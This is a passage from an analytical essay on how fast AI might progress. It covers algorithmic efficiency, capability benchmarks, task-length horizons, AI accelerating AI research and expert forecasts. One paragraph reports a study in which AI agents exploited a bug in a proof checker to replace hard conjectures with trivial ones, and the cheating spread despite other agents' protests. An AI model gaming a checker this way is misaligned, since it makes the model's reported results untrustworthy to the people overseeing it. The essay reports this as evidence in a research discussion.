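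| A new kind of algorithm | A breakthrough greatly reduces the need for data or energy | Nobody can predict when it will come or what new problems it will have |
| Large groups of AGIs | Cheap copies that communicate quickly and divide up the work | The difficulty of coordination, and errors that spread through the group |
| AI that improves AI | Each generation speeds up work on the next | Slow experiments, harder research and poor tests of progress |

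The routes can operate together, so a problem with one doesn't necessarily stop the others. If individual systems stopped improving at about human level, falling costs might still allow companies to run millions of them. Byrnes's undiscovered core belongs to the second route. Hanson's large community resembles the third, except that a single company could own it.

More computing power is not enough for a system that searches blindly. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on almost all realistic problems, including chess, and that progress comes from heuristics and other ways of narrowing the search. Learned content may therefore be what makes extra computing power useful.

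They doubt that the growing difficulty of research will slow progress much once AI can do the research. It took decades to increase the number of chip researchers 18-fold, but a company might increase the number of copies of an AI researcher 20-fold within hours by moving computers from other work. But the copies would still have to wait for experiments, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or the construction of a chip factory.

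A more fundamental obstacle might be that AI systems learn mainly from concepts people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a language model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, the speed of experiments, rather than of computers, might set the pace of AI progress. But this would limit individual systems more than large groups of systems, and AI that learns by acting in the world might overcome it.

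It may also become hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. People can't easily judge the work of a system that is better than they are, and automatic tests can have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents noticed the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. A feedback loop that relied on such a checker would have rewarded the agents for cheating better.

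Finally, an accident, a public backlash or new laws could lead people to slow AI down even when faster progress is technically possible. Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries could override such efforts. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would gain months at most, because so many groups could build the kind of AI he expects. If AI instead continues to need enormous data centres, governments will have far fewer projects to watch.

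## Measured progress and what forecasters conclude

The growth model of takeoff depends on how much AI improves with further research and how much AI adds to that research. Measurements of both now exist, but many come from the companies that build the systems.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of its growth to many small changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments on language models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

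They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they trained small transformers and undid one improvement at a time, such as a change to the formula each neuron applies to its inputs. They measured how much more computation the altered network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

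The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its value grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Developers also made a large change in how they divide computing between a bigger network and more training text. They favoured bigger networks until 2022, when experiments showed that both should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7.

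Together the two changes multiply efficiency by about 1,300. The reconstructed total gain is a factor of 3,360, so everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

The largest network in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the values for 2023 are extrapolated to far larger models. The total also omits better data selection and tokenization, because their value is highly uncertain. If they were worth a factor of five, the highest estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite, the share of the two large changes would fall to about 74 percent. That is still a clear majority, so the claim about many incremental changes looks doubtful for pretraining. It may be truer of the reinforcement learning and agent software that developers have added since.

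This supports Yudkowsky's view that progress depends on a few deep insights, but the insights didn't cause sudden jumps. One large idea can look like years of steady progress if its advantage grows with computing. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. The computing behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage would double every 20 months even without further inventions. Algorithms would seem to improve exponentially when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with the first transformer.

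The result also counts somewhat against a takeoff driven by software alone, because the largest gains appeared only as developers used more computers. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold gain over the whole period. Byrnes expects an algorithm that would reach superintelligence on a single gaming card, and nothing in that record resembles it.

### Two measures of capability

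The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. If a third model scored 90 percent on one test and 40 percent on another, the second test is harder, so a score of 60 percent on it indicates more ability than the same score on the first.

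According to Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase averaged about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that progress became about 90 percent faster around April 2024.

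The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so "90 percent faster" partly reflects the scale Epoch chose. The index also becomes less informative once models answer nearly every question correctly on the hardest tests, as they now do on FrontierMath's Tier 4, because those tests can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what they require.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon will still fail at some ten-minute tasks, and it may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

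METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, but this has little effect on the trend, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows enough to offset that in about six weeks.

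The projected date depends much more on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double 5.4 more times to reach 500 hours (about three months of work). That would happen in late 2027 if it doubles every four months, the pace in several recent estimates, and in spring 2029 if it doubles about every seven months, the average since 2019.

Both measures therefore rose faster from around 2024, about when companies began to train models to reason at length, but neither jumped. Both average over many tests, which can hide jumps in individual abilities. If 50 abilities each appeared overnight, but on different nights, the average would still rise smoothly. A newly discovered general ability, however, should raise many scores at once, so the smooth record is fair evidence that no model gained one in these years. Ruthenis would agree, since he thinks language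 models still lack general intelligence.

OpenAI has since proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Perplexity is another form of log-loss. A loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8, as if the model had to guess among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity can keep falling after models have mastered every test, but it isn't obvious how much added ability a given fall represents.

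### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few percent of its code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, across its research as a whole, the share of work Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

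The two findings are compatible because, as with Engelbart's tools, making about a quarter of the work instantaneous would speed up the whole by only about a third.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such gains would sustain an acceleration without additional people or computers. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which researchers add to it, and C the capability of AI. Let ε(Y, X) be the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

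ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect, which describes whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find. The product describes the loop in which better algorithms produce better AI, which then finds more algorithms. If the direct effect is 0.4, the product has to be more than 0.6.

From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about four times at the threshold. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the gain per point has been rising and could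 pass the threshold soon. The estimate is fragile because it relies on reported speed-ups among AI engineers and on a flawed index.

OpenAI's data can also be read in more than one way. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's results on real research tasks in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and found them flat. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. So a company can truthfully say that AI completes long research tasks while its researchers still spend much of their time helping.

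Other indicators could make progress look better or worse, and companies decide what to publish. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

In the autumn, METR reported from inside Anthropic, which gave it a partly independent view of the company's progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the causes multiply, AI accounts for a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7.

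This estimate is the strongest evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research. It doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's September finding, because it is later and its range includes speeds well below a doubling. Even a lasting doubling wouldn't be an explosion, because research would reach each milestone in half the time but wouldn't keep getting faster.

None of these measurements show whether the AI systems rely on a simple core or on accumulated content. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising model training, from the broad ones that most work requires. A feedback loop could greatly speed up progress in the narrow capabilities while medicine or management improved much more slowly. That outcome is more likely if the accumulated-content view is right.

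### Forecasts of different things

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median chance of 80 percent that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' medians suggest roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

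The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts AI progress by combining judgement with a mathematical model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

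The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now expected METR's time horizon to double about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80 percent reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

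That second change shows how much the method depends on judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half.

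After METR's report on Anthropic, all the contributors to Lifland and colleagues' forecast said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. Lifland and colleagues published the change quickly and allow that the modelling, which relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range, may contain errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and argues that much of the change in forecasts corrects an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting.

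Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff but now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

The third forecast comes from more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence and mostly avoid dates, though they mention tentative extrapolations for mid-2028:

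| Forecast | Method | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Survey | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Model and judgement | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
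| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Review of evidence | AI that completes AI research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, on some extrapolations |

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those values and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

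Those conditions are demanding. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed, and say they lack direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would limit the pace. They also agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

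Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. For example, if the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the first five doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The first 30 take about 48 months in total, but infinitely many would take forever. Chan and colleagues would count this as an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not.

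None of the forecasts has an input for whether intelligence is formal or heuristic. They rely on expert opinion, trends in performance and the effects of AI on research, and an AI could produce the same results by proof, guesswork or a mixture. But the structure of intelligence affects how to interpret the gap between 2027 and 2050, much of which comes from comparing one digital occupation with every non-physical one. If AIs that excel at AI research would soon master the other occupations, the two dates are rival forecasts of nearly the same event. The early date for AI research is compatible with a much later one for AGI if each occupation needs its own stock of experience.

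### What would count against a simple core

Smooth progress so far is compatible with a simple core of intelligence, whether or not developers have found it. If nobody has found it, other methods should show the same gradual improvement whether or not it exists, so that improvement isn't evidence either way. If developers already have it, because pretraining and reinforcement learning are the short general algorithm, capability could rise steadily simply because the amount of computing power does.

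A long search that finds nothing would be evidence against an undiscovered core. Suppose we start with a 50 percent probability that the core exists, and that researchers would have a 5 percent chance of finding it each year if it does. Ten years without success would lower the probability to about 37 percent. If automated researchers did a hundred years' worth of searching in a few years and still found nothing, it would fall below 1 percent. Byrnes could object that language models lack the kind of insight needed to find the core, so their failure would count for much less than this calculation implies. That objection would be weaker if the same systems had made discoveries of comparable depth in other sciences.

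If neuroscientists found that the regions of the human cortex learn by many different rules, each suited to its own task, Byrnes would lose his main example of a simple core.

If language models reached AGI only after separate training in thousands of fields, this would show that general intelligence doesn't need an undiscovered core, though a shorter route might still exist. The clearest evidence for such a route would be a small system that learned many unrelated fields quickly, from about as much experience as a person gets, without developers adjusting it for each field.
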